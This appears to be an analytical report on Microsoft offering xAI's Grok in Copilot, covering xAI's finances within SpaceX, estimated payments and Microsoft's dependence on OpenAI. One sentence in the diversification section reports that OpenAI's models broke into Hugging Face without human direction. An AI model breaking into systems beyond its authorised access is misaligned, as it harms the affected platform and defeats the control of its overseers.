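There is even less evidence on how well Grok does office work. No independent comparison of Grok with GPT and Claude inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint was widely known by early December. GitHub's tests were internal and covered programming. Windows Central credited Grok with "multi-step logic and mathematical prowess" without citing a test.

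Musk was more critical of a different version, Grok 4.7. When he postponed it, he wrote that it still gave up too early on hard tasks it could do and "isn’t yet sufficiently rigorous in checking its work", Quintet reported. xAI was holding the model back to fix these faults, so his criticism can't be assumed to apply to the Grok in Copilot. But such faults would be serious in a spreadsheet assistant, which might reconcile only nine of twelve months without flagging that the other three were unfinished.

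Copilot would be a good place to run the missing test. A customer in the preview could plant a few errors in a workbook, give copies to GPT, Claude and Grok, and count how many errors each model finds and how many new ones it adds. The differences would come mostly from the models. The comparison might be a little unfair to Grok at first, because Microsoft has had much longer to adapt Copilot's instructions to GPT and Claude.

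Microsoft's own evidence from the preview has a different weakness. The people who tried Grok had joined an early-access program, worked for an organisation that had switched xAI on, and in many cases had probably picked Grok from the menu. They are likely to be more curious about it than the average user, and perhaps to like it more. Their ratings could help Microsoft find faults, but would be a poor guide to how Grok would do if Auto began sending it everyone's requests.

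### Grok's status in December 2026

Windows Central expected general support for Grok to follow the preview, but Microsoft had set no date. In early December 2026 the September terms were still the latest known, so Grok remained a limited preview. Microsoft was not known to have added Grok to Copilot's general chat, made it the default for any task or confirmed which version customers were using.

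## What the Copilot deal offered xAI

Neither Microsoft nor SpaceX has published a price, a minimum purchase or a duration for Grok in Copilot. The chief executives' posts about the deal didn't include these terms either. Nadella promised "more model choice", and Musk wrote that Grok would make his Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations "10 times better", according to *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot* (Mullick, 2026).

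The known terms cover customers' data and access, not payment to xAI. Customers pay Microsoft for a Copilot licence, and xAI is Microsoft's subprocessor, so any payment to xAI presumably comes from Microsoft. Microsoft could be paying per token, paying a fee for reserved capacity, or paying nothing during the preview.

Grok's price in GitHub Copilot, at least, is public. GitHub (2026) added Grok 4.7 on 21 September, nine days after the Office announcement, and charges customers xAI's list price for it, as it did for Grok 4.5 and 4.6. GitHub may have negotiated a discount for itself.

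Besides paying xAI, the deal could bring it users at companies that already buy Office and improve its reputation with cautious buyers. How much each benefit was worth depends on the users and reputation xAI already had.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, according to PitchBook (2026). SpaceX's *S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing that June, explains that the merger would combine SpaceX's rockets and satellite network with xAI's AI development, and that SpaceX believed it could launch large numbers of satellites that do AI computing. The reasons it gave for the merger did not include office software.

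SpaceX's AI segment includes the social network X as well as Grok. According to an unofficial compilation of the company's figures by jmaietta, the segment had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, with $1.84 billion from advertising and $1.36 billion from "AI solutions and infrastructure". The investor Tunguz noted in an analysis of the S-1 that the segment lost $6.4 billion that year as it built data centres and trained Grok.

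Companies paid at most $1.36 billion for Grok in 2025, and probably well below that, because the figure presumably includes individual subscriptions. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's total sales had reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, announced an annual rate of $14 billion in February 2026. xAI was therefore a small supplier to companies when it joined SpaceX.

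The segment then grew quickly, mostly by renting out computers. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from cloud agreements signed that quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Everything else, including X's advertising and Grok, brought in less than $1 billion.

One customer, which SpaceX called "Customer B", accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue that quarter. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* suggests, based on that figure, that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's revenue was about $7.8 billion, so Customer B paid roughly $1.5 billion. If it was Anthropic, a rival paid SpaceX more in three months than xAI's "AI solutions and infrastructure" had earned in all of 2025.

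Cory Johnson, a market strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, said in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that SpaceX had computing capacity to rent out because Grok had not impressed in a competitive market. That can't be the whole explanation, since SpaceX was also building new capacity for outside customers. But a company with a very popular model would probably have kept more of its chips for its own use.

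In the third quarter, revenue at SpaceX's AI segment, by then renamed Super Intelligence, reached $7.56 billion and overtook revenue at Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) listed Anthropic and Google among the companies leasing computing capacity from the segment. Advertising brought in $538 million and "solutions and infrastructure" $7.022 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue* (2026). SpaceX attributed the growth mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of the coding tool Cursor, and greater adoption of Grok, but these figures don't show how much Grok's users paid.

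The AI segment's loss shrank from $2.47 billion in the first quarter to $1.26 billion in the second, according to Fortune (2026). In the third, SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion, of which the division that includes Starlink contributed $2.37 billion. Rockets and AI together therefore made about $420 million. Rockets had lost money in 2025, so the AI segment probably made a profit that quarter.

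### How much Microsoft might pay

Grok's list price varies widely by model. In 2025 xAI charged developers $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4. It charged 20 cents and 50 cents for Grok 4.1 Fast, the model later offered in Copilot Studio. Microsoft has not said which version of Grok is in Office, and a customer of its size can usually negotiate a discount, so list prices are only a rough guide to what Microsoft pays.

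Suppose Microsoft pays $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that an average request contains 10,000 tokens and Grok's answer 1,000. Each request then costs 3 cents, with 2 cents for the input and 1 cent for the output.

If 100,000 people each make 20 requests a day for 250 working days, they make 500 million requests a year. Microsoft would pay xAI $10 million for the input and $5 million for the output. The table shows the payments for more or fewer requests.

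| Who uses Grok | Requests a year | Payment to xAI a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 people, 10 requests a day | 25 million | $0.75 million |
| 100,000 people, 20 requests a day | 500 million | $15 million |
| 1 million people, 20 requests a day | 5 billion | $150 million |
| 30 million people, 10 requests a day, with Auto sending 5 percent to Grok | 3.75 billion | $113 million |

The first two rows are closer to a limited preview. The last row would require Microsoft to release Grok to all Copilot customers and let Auto choose it, and Microsoft had done neither by early December.

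The number of tokens could change these results more than the number of users could. A long Excel task takes many calls to the model, and these usually repeat much of the same text. If each request in the second row took ten calls of the same size, the payment would rise from $15 million to $150 million. Model makers often charge less for repeated text, so the increase would probably be smaller.

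The price could move the total in the other direction. The second row's total would be $22.5 million at the 2025 price of Grok 4 and $1.25 million at the 2025 price of Grok 4.1 Fast. At the lower price, xAI would need twelve times as many requests to earn the original $15 million.

All these sums are small for SpaceX. Its AI segment took in about $82 million a day in the third quarter, so $15 million is less than five hours' revenue and $150 million is less than two days'. Grok's own business is a fairer comparison. The $113 million in the last row would equal about 8 percent of what the segment earned from AI solutions and infrastructure in 2025.

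xAI would also have to pay for running the model, and SpaceX, like Microsoft, gives up rent on every chip it uses for Copilot. If Anthropic and Google pay well, SpaceX might make more money by leasing the machines than by selling Grok's answers to Microsoft. At preview volumes it would hardly notice the difference.

Investors had little reason to react to a deal of this size, and no established outlet is known to have linked any movement in SpaceX's shares to it. Microsoft announced the deal on a Saturday, when the stock market was closed. SpaceX's shares rose more than 8 percent in late trading on 20 October, but *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) attributes the rise to the quarterly results. The shares had fallen 11 percent after the previous results, according to The Next Web.

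### Access to companies that already buy Office

Access to Office customers may be worth more to xAI than the payments. Craig Moffett, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, argued in October that the AI investment boom ultimately depends on businesses outside the technology sector paying for AI. EconoTimes, which reported the argument, noted that SpaceX did not identify its cloud customers' industries in its filing or disclose how much of the AI segment's revenue came from outside technology. The named customers, Anthropic and Google, are AI developers themselves.

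SpaceX is spending on the assumption that demand will last. Its AI segment accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending in the third quarter. In *SpaceX Q3 2026*, Boucher (2026) reports that the finance chief expected total capital spending of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, so the company could afford this for a while. But if Anthropic later needs less rented computing, SpaceX will want other uses for its machines, and running Grok is an obvious one.

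Office reaches the kind of customer Moffett had in mind. A hospital buying Grok directly would normally have to review xAI's security, agree on a contract and arrange payment, which can take months. If it already has Copilot and is in the Frontier program, an administrator can allow xAI under Microsoft's terms. Staff can then try Grok on documents they already have.

But the hospital remains Microsoft's customer. When Grok 4 was being prepared for Azure in 2025, Warren wrote that the cloud service gave xAI "direct access to Microsoft’s enterprise customers". Copilot Studio customers also had a separate relationship with xAI, under xAI's own terms. Grok in Word gives xAI less than either, because Microsoft holds the contract, sets the price and decides where Grok appears. Microsoft can also move the work to another model without the customer signing anything.

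Some users who like Grok in Word might later buy xAI's own products. Listing Grok by name in the menu makes this more likely, but only among people who open the menu. If Auto eventually sends Grok a large share of requests, xAI could earn more while fewer users know which model answered.

SpaceX seems to expect its near-term growth to come from outside the Copilot deal. In August its managers expected cloud services to remain the largest contributor, according to S&P Global (2026). They were aiming for a total annual revenue rate of $100 billion by the end of the year. The revenue in the table's most optimistic row would be 0.15 percent of that.

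### Microsoft's approval as a reference

xAI also gained something to show other buyers. A bank considering Grok can now see that xAI has passed Microsoft's assessment of subprocessors. For a supplier known for Grok's scandals on X, this is useful evidence that at least its data handling meets a large company's standards.

xAI's status as a Microsoft subprocessor is weaker evidence about Grok itself, for which Microsoft published no test results. A bank that bought Grok directly would also not get Microsoft's instructions and safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI are subprocessors too, so the status removes a disadvantage for xAI but does not put it ahead of them.

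That month, GitHub Copilot enabled Grok 4.7 for companies by default, so programmers could use it without waiting for approval unless an administrator had turned off the general setting for new models or blocked this one. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 had been off by default. The change is not evidence of particular confidence in Grok, because the same rule covers new models in general.

The value of Microsoft's approval to xAI will depend a good deal on whether Microsoft makes Grok generally available after the preview. If it does, xAI can say that Grok passed a trial with office workers, but if Microsoft drops the model, other buyers may reasonably ask why.

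### Partners who are also rivals

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its purpose as a non-profit. That November he added Microsoft as a defendant, alleging that it had helped OpenAI do so. Microsoft put Grok on Azure six months later, so the lawsuit evidently did not stop it from doing business with xAI.

They also compete for programmers. In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI code editor Cursor, for $60 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. Cursor competes directly with GitHub Copilot, and Anysphere built it on the open-source code of Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. By early December SpaceX had renamed Cursor Grok Build, according to DevOps.com's *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

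SpaceX now supplies Grok to GitHub Copilot and owns Cursor, one of Copilot's main rivals. GitHub needs good models from SpaceX, but SpaceX would rather have programmers use Cursor. Microsoft has a similar relationship with Anthropic, which supplies Claude to GitHub Copilot and competes with it through Claude Code. Such arrangements can last as long as both sides make money from them, but the supplier could always release its newest model in its own product first. GitHub got Grok 4.7 in September, after SpaceX bought Cursor, so SpaceX was not withholding all of its new models.

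The price of Cursor also suggests how much SpaceX values having its own customers. Cursor has paying users, sets its own prices and can choose its users' default model. Microsoft has those advantages in Word. xAI's Excel add-in would give xAI similar control over a much smaller product, if enough people installed it.

Copilot may therefore be most useful to xAI for finding out whether office workers want Grok. But Microsoft sees the feedback and usage figures first, and xAI is allowed to use customers' data only to provide the service. How much xAI can learn depends on what Microsoft shares, which the companies have not published either.

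Musk was enthusiastic in September, but on 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He was comparing the models in general, so Grok could still be better at particular Office tasks. But Claude is in the same Copilot menu, and Copilot users pay the same licence fee whichever model they choose, so a lower price for Grok would give them no reason to pick it.

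Auto takes cost into account, so xAI could win work there by charging Microsoft less than Anthropic does. It would also have to undercut both the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs under licence and Microsoft's own small model in Excel.

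## September to December 2026: how far Microsoft still relied on OpenAI

Adding Grok was at most a small step away from OpenAI. In the ten weeks after announcing it, Microsoft added five more models to Copilot, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also brought Claude into the EU Data Boundary. In late October, Microsoft reported $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in three months, up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous financial year.

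### Copilot's models after Grok

Microsoft added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Copilot on 22 September, according to its list of Copilot announcements. It had added Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 11 November, and the list describes it only as available in Copilot. Grok isn't on the list, but neither is GPT-6.2, so we can't infer anything about Grok's standing from its absence.

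GPT-6.2 came to Copilot on 20 November in two versions, Sol and the more powerful Astra. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) explains who could use them and notes that availability might vary by region and organisation. The table compares them with Grok under its September terms.

| | Grok | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Frontier users | Eligible users | Frontier users |
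| Copilot Chat | No | Eligible users | Frontier users |
| Copilot Cowork | No | Eligible users | Eligible users |
| Regions | Not the EU, EFTA or the UK | Worldwide | Worldwide |

Sol therefore reached far more people than Grok. But in Word, Astra had the same early-access limit as Grok, so inclusion in the Frontier program does not by itself show that Microsoft distrusts a model.

For administrators who want to control access, the November post points to Microsoft's page on OpenAI as a subprocessor. At least some requests to GPT-6.2 therefore probably go to OpenAI's own servers, as some requests to GPT-5.6 had since July.

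The change to Claude on 5 November may have mattered more than any of these releases. It gave European companies that had to keep their data inside the Boundary a second outside supplier, since until then they could use GPT but not Claude. They could not use Grok because Microsoft had kept it out of Europe.

### Who answers Copilot's requests

Microsoft does not appear to have published the share of Copilot requests that each supplier answers, though it gives similar figures for other products. In the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, Nadella said one of Microsoft's own models handled more than 40 percent of the scans in a security tool. He said another had 3 million users in GitHub Copilot in a single month, roughly 6 percent of the 50 million users GitHub Copilot had in July. For Copilot in Office, he gave only the proportion of queries that use auto mode.

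The limited indirect evidence suggests that Microsoft still relied mainly on OpenAI. In June Berry still called GPT the default, and in July it became Microsoft's preferred model. Quartz (2026) reported that the two companies had worked together to optimise GPT-5.6 for office work. Auto also chooses models partly on cost, which probably favours GPT over Claude and Grok. But MAI is cheaper still for simple Excel work, and this evidence is not enough to calculate a percentage.

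Even the percentage of Copilot requests that GPT answers would not show how much Copilot depends on OpenAI, because other models might handle some of those requests equally well. Suppose GPT answers 80 of every 100 requests, but Claude could take over 75 of them without users noticing. Copilot then needs GPT for only five. It would depend on GPT more if GPT answered only 30 requests but every other model got those 30 wrong.

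The best test of Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI would be to turn OpenAI's models off and see how much worse Copilot became. Microsoft may have tried this internally, but it has published no results. Anthropic would also suddenly need enough computing capacity to serve most of Copilot's users. When Microsoft offered Claude more widely in Europe in May, it made availability subject to Anthropic's capacity.

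### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI as a customer is easier to measure, and it grew during 2026. Prior reported that Microsoft's annual filing disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June. This had risen to $7.2 billion by the end of September, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

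| | Year to June 2026 | Quarter to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from OpenAI | $24.1 billion (average of $6.0 billion a quarter) | $10 billion |
| Microsoft's total revenue | $331.8 billion | $92.3 billion |
| OpenAI's share of total revenue | 7.3% | 10.8% |
| Microsoft's cloud revenue | $214 billion | $63.9 billion |
| OpenAI's payments compared with cloud revenue | 11% | 16% |

The last row assumes that Microsoft counts everything OpenAI pays as cloud revenue, which it may not do for the revenue share.

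The $10 billion from OpenAI was more than Microsoft earned that quarter from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). It was also nearly four times what Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, could have brought in. Thirty million Copilot seats at the list price come to $2.7 billion a quarter.

24matins multiplied the quarter's figure by four to get $40 billion a year, which is a fair guide only if OpenAI's spending stays level. The $7.2 billion debt is money OpenAI owes for purchases Microsoft has already counted as revenue, so it isn't additional revenue. It equals about 66 days of sales to OpenAI at the September quarter's rate, which would be normal for a large customer that pays two months after being billed.

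Microsoft has not disclosed how much of this revenue is for computing and how much is OpenAI's revenue share. OpenAI's sales were running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, halfway through Microsoft's financial year. If OpenAI pays the reported 20 percent, Microsoft would receive roughly $4 billion in revenue share for the year, leaving about $20 billion for computing. OpenAI would have needed sales of about $60 billion for the revenue share to make up half of the $24.1 billion.

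24matins also relayed a TechCrunch report, based on leaked documents, that Microsoft received $865.8 million from revenue sharing in the first nine months of 2025. That figure was net, presumably after subtracting what Microsoft paid OpenAI, so the gross amount it received could have been much larger.

Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, said he would view the revenue "more favorably" the more of it came from computing services to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. But providing computing is expensive, while a revenue share costs Microsoft almost nothing to collect. Prior said Microsoft has not disclosed its profit margin on the OpenAI business, so we can't tell how much of the $24.1 billion it kept as profit.

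These figures also omit some of what Microsoft earns from OpenAI's technology. When a bank uses GPT through Azure, it pays Microsoft, so the sale presumably does not count as revenue from OpenAI. Such sales were strong that autumn. Nadella told investors that advances in OpenAI's models had directly benefited Azure. Hood said Microsoft had earned more per token than it expected and mentioned good margins on high-quality models. If OpenAI stopped producing leading models, Microsoft could lose some of that business even if OpenAI paid its own bills on time.

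### The 70 percent estimate

Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June, and probably about 70 percent. Microsoft disclosed its $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI but not its total AI revenue, so Bloomberg estimated the total.

Bloomberg based its estimate on Microsoft's annual revenue run rate for AI, which scales sales over a short period up to a full year. In April 2026 Nadella said that this rate had passed $37 billion, according to Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026). Microsoft also reported that it was 123 percent higher than a year earlier. Bloomberg assumed that growth had continued at that pace, which gave about $34 billion for the year, according to its explanation quoted in Zitron's *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*.

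We can reproduce this total with a simple calculation. If $37 billion is four times the March quarter's revenue, Microsoft's AI business took in $9.25 billion that quarter. Growth of 123 percent a year is about 22 percent a quarter, so we can use that rate to estimate revenue for the quarters before and after.

| Quarter ending | Estimated AI revenue |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $6.19 billion |
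| December 2025 | $7.57 billion |
| March 2026 | $9.25 billion |
| June 2026 | $11.30 billion |
| Full year | $34.31 billion |

Dividing $24.1 billion by $34.3 billion gives 70 percent.

Dividing by the $37 billion run rate instead gives 65 percent, a figure Zitron also discusses, but this compares actual revenue with a projection. The $24.1 billion is what OpenAI's business brought in over twelve months, while the $37 billion is what Microsoft's AI business would have brought in over a year if every quarter had matched the March quarter. Sales were growing, so revenue in the two earlier quarters was lower. Revenue in the June quarter was probably higher, which offsets part of the difference and is why the result is off by only about five points.

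The 70 percent figure could be too high or too low. Zitron noted that a run rate can be a single month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If Microsoft used March alone, the same method gives about $32 billion for the year, and OpenAI's share rises to 75 percent. The share was lower if growth sped up in the spring.

The estimate also assumes that Microsoft's AI total includes everything OpenAI pays, but Microsoft has not defined that total precisely. On the July call, Microsoft named OpenAI among the customers using machines built on Cobalt, its general-purpose processor, so OpenAI buys some ordinary computing as well as AI chips. If $4 billion of OpenAI's payments fell outside the AI total, its share of that total would be about 59 percent.

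The estimate may be a little high, because it leaves only about $10 billion for all of Microsoft's other AI sales, including Copilot, GitHub Copilot and the models other companies rent on Azure. At a 30 percent discount, 30 million Copilot seats alone would bring in $7.6 billion a year. Microsoft had fewer seats for most of that year, so $10 billion is possible, but it seems low.

In all of these versions, OpenAI provided more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue. The Next Web concluded that Microsoft's effort to spread its risk had not changed "the number that matters". That number is the right one for an investor worried about OpenAI's ability to pay, but it can't show whether Copilot needs OpenAI's models, because it only measures where Microsoft's AI revenue comes from.

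### The case for real diversification

Copilot had one outside model supplier in August 2025. By November 2026 it had three, along with Microsoft's own models, and it was getting Anthropic's newest models about as often as OpenAI's. Microsoft had also shown with Copilot Cowork that it could build a feature around Claude and later favor GPT. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) described Microsoft as having gained an early lead from OpenAI and then relying on a mix of in-house and outside models.

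Nadella argued for this mostly on grounds of resilience. In July he pointed to a recent incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. He said a company might need one model to repair damage caused by another, and could not be "subject to the refusals of one model". Millward quoted him as saying that customers should not be "left high and dry" if a model went away for whatever reason.

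But most of this protection came from Claude. Suppose each supplier's models are unavailable 1 percent of the time and the failures are unrelated. With OpenAI alone, Copilot would have no model for about 88 hours a year. Adding Claude would cut that to 53 minutes, and adding Grok as well would cut it to about half a minute. Real failures are often related, since a government order or a fault in Microsoft's own software could affect every supplier at once, and then a third supplier adds even less. Most customers also had no access to Grok, so it could not take over for them.

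A third supplier is more useful against problems that develop slowly. If Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their prices or kept their best models for their own products, Microsoft would already have xAI connected and under contract. Microsoft's own models provide some of the same protection. Nadella said in October that Microsoft aims for them to match leading models within three to six months of release. If the lead changes every 60 days, as Spataro suggested, that delay would put Microsoft's models one and a half to three changes behind.

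Diversifying revenue is still mostly a goal for Microsoft. Millward reported that in October 2025, the day after Microsoft announced OpenAI's $250 billion order, Nadella said the company was willing to turn away business that was too concentrated. A year later he told investors that he wanted a broad base of business customers. Four customers buying a lot of capacity might give Microsoft a few good quarters, he said, but "that's not a business as far as I'm concerned".

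Microsoft made some progress in reducing its reliance on OpenAI. Between March and June 2026, all the growth in its backlog came from customers other than the companies developing frontier models. By October, more than 120,000 customers were using Foundry, the Azure service through which companies rent models and build agents, and Foundry's revenue had more than tripled in a year. But OpenAI's share of Microsoft's total revenue was higher in the September quarter than in the year before it.

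### More choice, much the same reliance

A sceptic would say Microsoft offers several models because customers like choice, while most of the work still goes to OpenAI. Most queries go through Auto, and Microsoft has a financial reason to prefer GPT. Berry wrote in June that Claude was supposed to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, but Claude had not replaced GPT as the default.

Microsoft's instructions to its own engineers fit this view. In early August Jay Parikh, who runs its CoreAI engineering group, told staff to make GPT-5.6 Sol their default in GitHub Copilot and use it most of the time. He wrote that moving work to OpenAI's models would help Microsoft get "greater value from our token investment", according to The Next Web. GitHub Copilot also offered them models from Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Microsoft evidently cared less about choice when it was paying for the usage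 itself.

In May the company had already cancelled most licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its Experiences and Devices group and told engineers there to move to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets*. That decision alone did not end their access to Claude, which GitHub Copilot includes. Together with Parikh's memo, though, it meant that Microsoft paid Anthropic for less work and made more use of a model it already had the right to run.

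This is good evidence that Microsoft preferred OpenAI's models, at least for programming, but weaker evidence that it had to rely on OpenAI. Parikh's reason was value for money, and he did not claim that Claude was unable to do the work. If OpenAI's models fell behind or its terms became worse, Microsoft could reverse the instruction with another memo.

The sceptic's case is strongest when applied to Grok itself, because Copilot already had Claude as a strong alternative to OpenAI's models and MAI for simple, low-cost work. No published test shows that Grok improves on them in Office.

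### Bargaining power over OpenAI

In July, IDM described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for position inside Microsoft's office products. A third competitor should make it easier for Microsoft to demand good terms from both, even if that competitor gets little work itself. Nadella praised this kind of competition in October, when he said of programming tools that customers want Anthropic and OpenAI "to compete for your workload, not once a quarter, but for every task".

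The argument works well for Anthropic and xAI, which presumably earn more when Copilot sends them more requests, but less well for OpenAI. Microsoft's executives say its licence to OpenAI's models is royalty free, so if Copilot moves a million requests from a GPT model on Azure to Grok, OpenAI loses no payment and Microsoft has to start paying xAI. Microsoft can only threaten income that OpenAI receives, such as any fees for requests sent through OpenAI's API.

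Carrying out a larger threat would also be expensive, since moving every request to a bought model would add $3.6 billion a year to Microsoft's costs, based on the earlier illustrative figures. Microsoft also still owned about 24 percent of OpenAI in September, according to 24matins, so it would bear part of any damage it did to OpenAI.

The timing also gives the argument little support. Microsoft added Claude to Copilot about five weeks before the October 2025 contract, so Claude could have strengthened Microsoft's position in those talks, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Grok arrived after both revisions of the contract, so it could only help Microsoft in later negotiations, perhaps over what happens when the licence ends in 2032.

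Microsoft's computing capacity probably gives it more power over OpenAI than Grok does. Demand for Azure exceeds supply, and Nadella said in October that Microsoft might sell more capacity to its large customers if the price was right, but would otherwise be patient and build its broader business.

OpenAI has been gaining alternatives to Microsoft too. Since April it has been free to work with Amazon's cloud, as CentrumXP noted. It also sells ChatGPT directly to companies and has its own platform for business agents, Frontier. Companies that want GPT therefore no longer have to get it from Microsoft, and may already be paying OpenAI for an assistant that does some of what Copilot does.

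OpenAI still has good reasons to want a prominent place in Copilot. When GPT-5.6 became the preferred model, OpenAI promoted the news as bringing its latest flagship models to tools people use every day. Companies that get good results from GPT in Word may be more willing to buy ChatGPT or build on OpenAI's API. Microsoft can take away that visibility by preferring another model, which may be its most effective way to use Grok or Claude against OpenAI.

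### Interchangeable models

Microsoft's explanation is more ambitious. Nadella said in July that every model is substitutable. If so, no single maker can charge much for one, and customers will pay instead for what is harder to replace, which in an office means the software, files and permissions around the model.

Grok fits this explanation better than the others. A third model that is roughly as good as the first two adds little to what Copilot can do, but it makes each supplier easier to replace. Microsoft added new models quickly that autumn, which suggests that it could connect them without rebuilding Copilot each time.

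In October Microsoft began offering the harness behind Copilot to Foundry customers, who could use it to build agents with models of their choice. It also released Copilot Fusion, which combines several models in GitHub Copilot. Microsoft said Fusion matched the quality of leading models at up to 77 percent lower cost. Those savings may not carry over from programming, where tests can often confirm that an answer works, to tasks like writing a memo or preparing a budget.

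Some of OpenAI's products already depend on Microsoft's services. In July Nadella named ChatGPT among the assistants using Web IQ, Microsoft's service for giving AI agents information from the web. In October he said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was adopting Microsoft's system for limiting what agents can do on a Windows computer. Microsoft can earn money or keep some control through these services even when a customer chooses OpenAI's assistant over Copilot.

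The weakness of this strategy is that a better model can still be worth a great deal. On the October call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how Microsoft's progress with its own models fitted with OpenAI's 11 percent share of revenue. Nadella called OpenAI's recent models "fantastic" and said he was thrilled with its progress on Astra. He said customers should use a new model when it performs well on what matters to them. They could then combine several models, or train their own, and return to the best one when the next version came out. If customers do this, OpenAI can keep charging a high price for its newest model as long as it keeps releasing better ones.

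Microsoft's layer also depends partly on OpenAI. On the April call, Microsoft said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their costs. One of its two examples was Copilot's use of Work IQ to search for information in several steps, which is part of the layer that is supposed to work with any model. Microsoft did not explain which OpenAI technology it had used or whether the improvement works equally well with Claude and Grok. If it works best with GPT, Copilot would lose more by replacing GPT than a comparison of the models alone would suggest.
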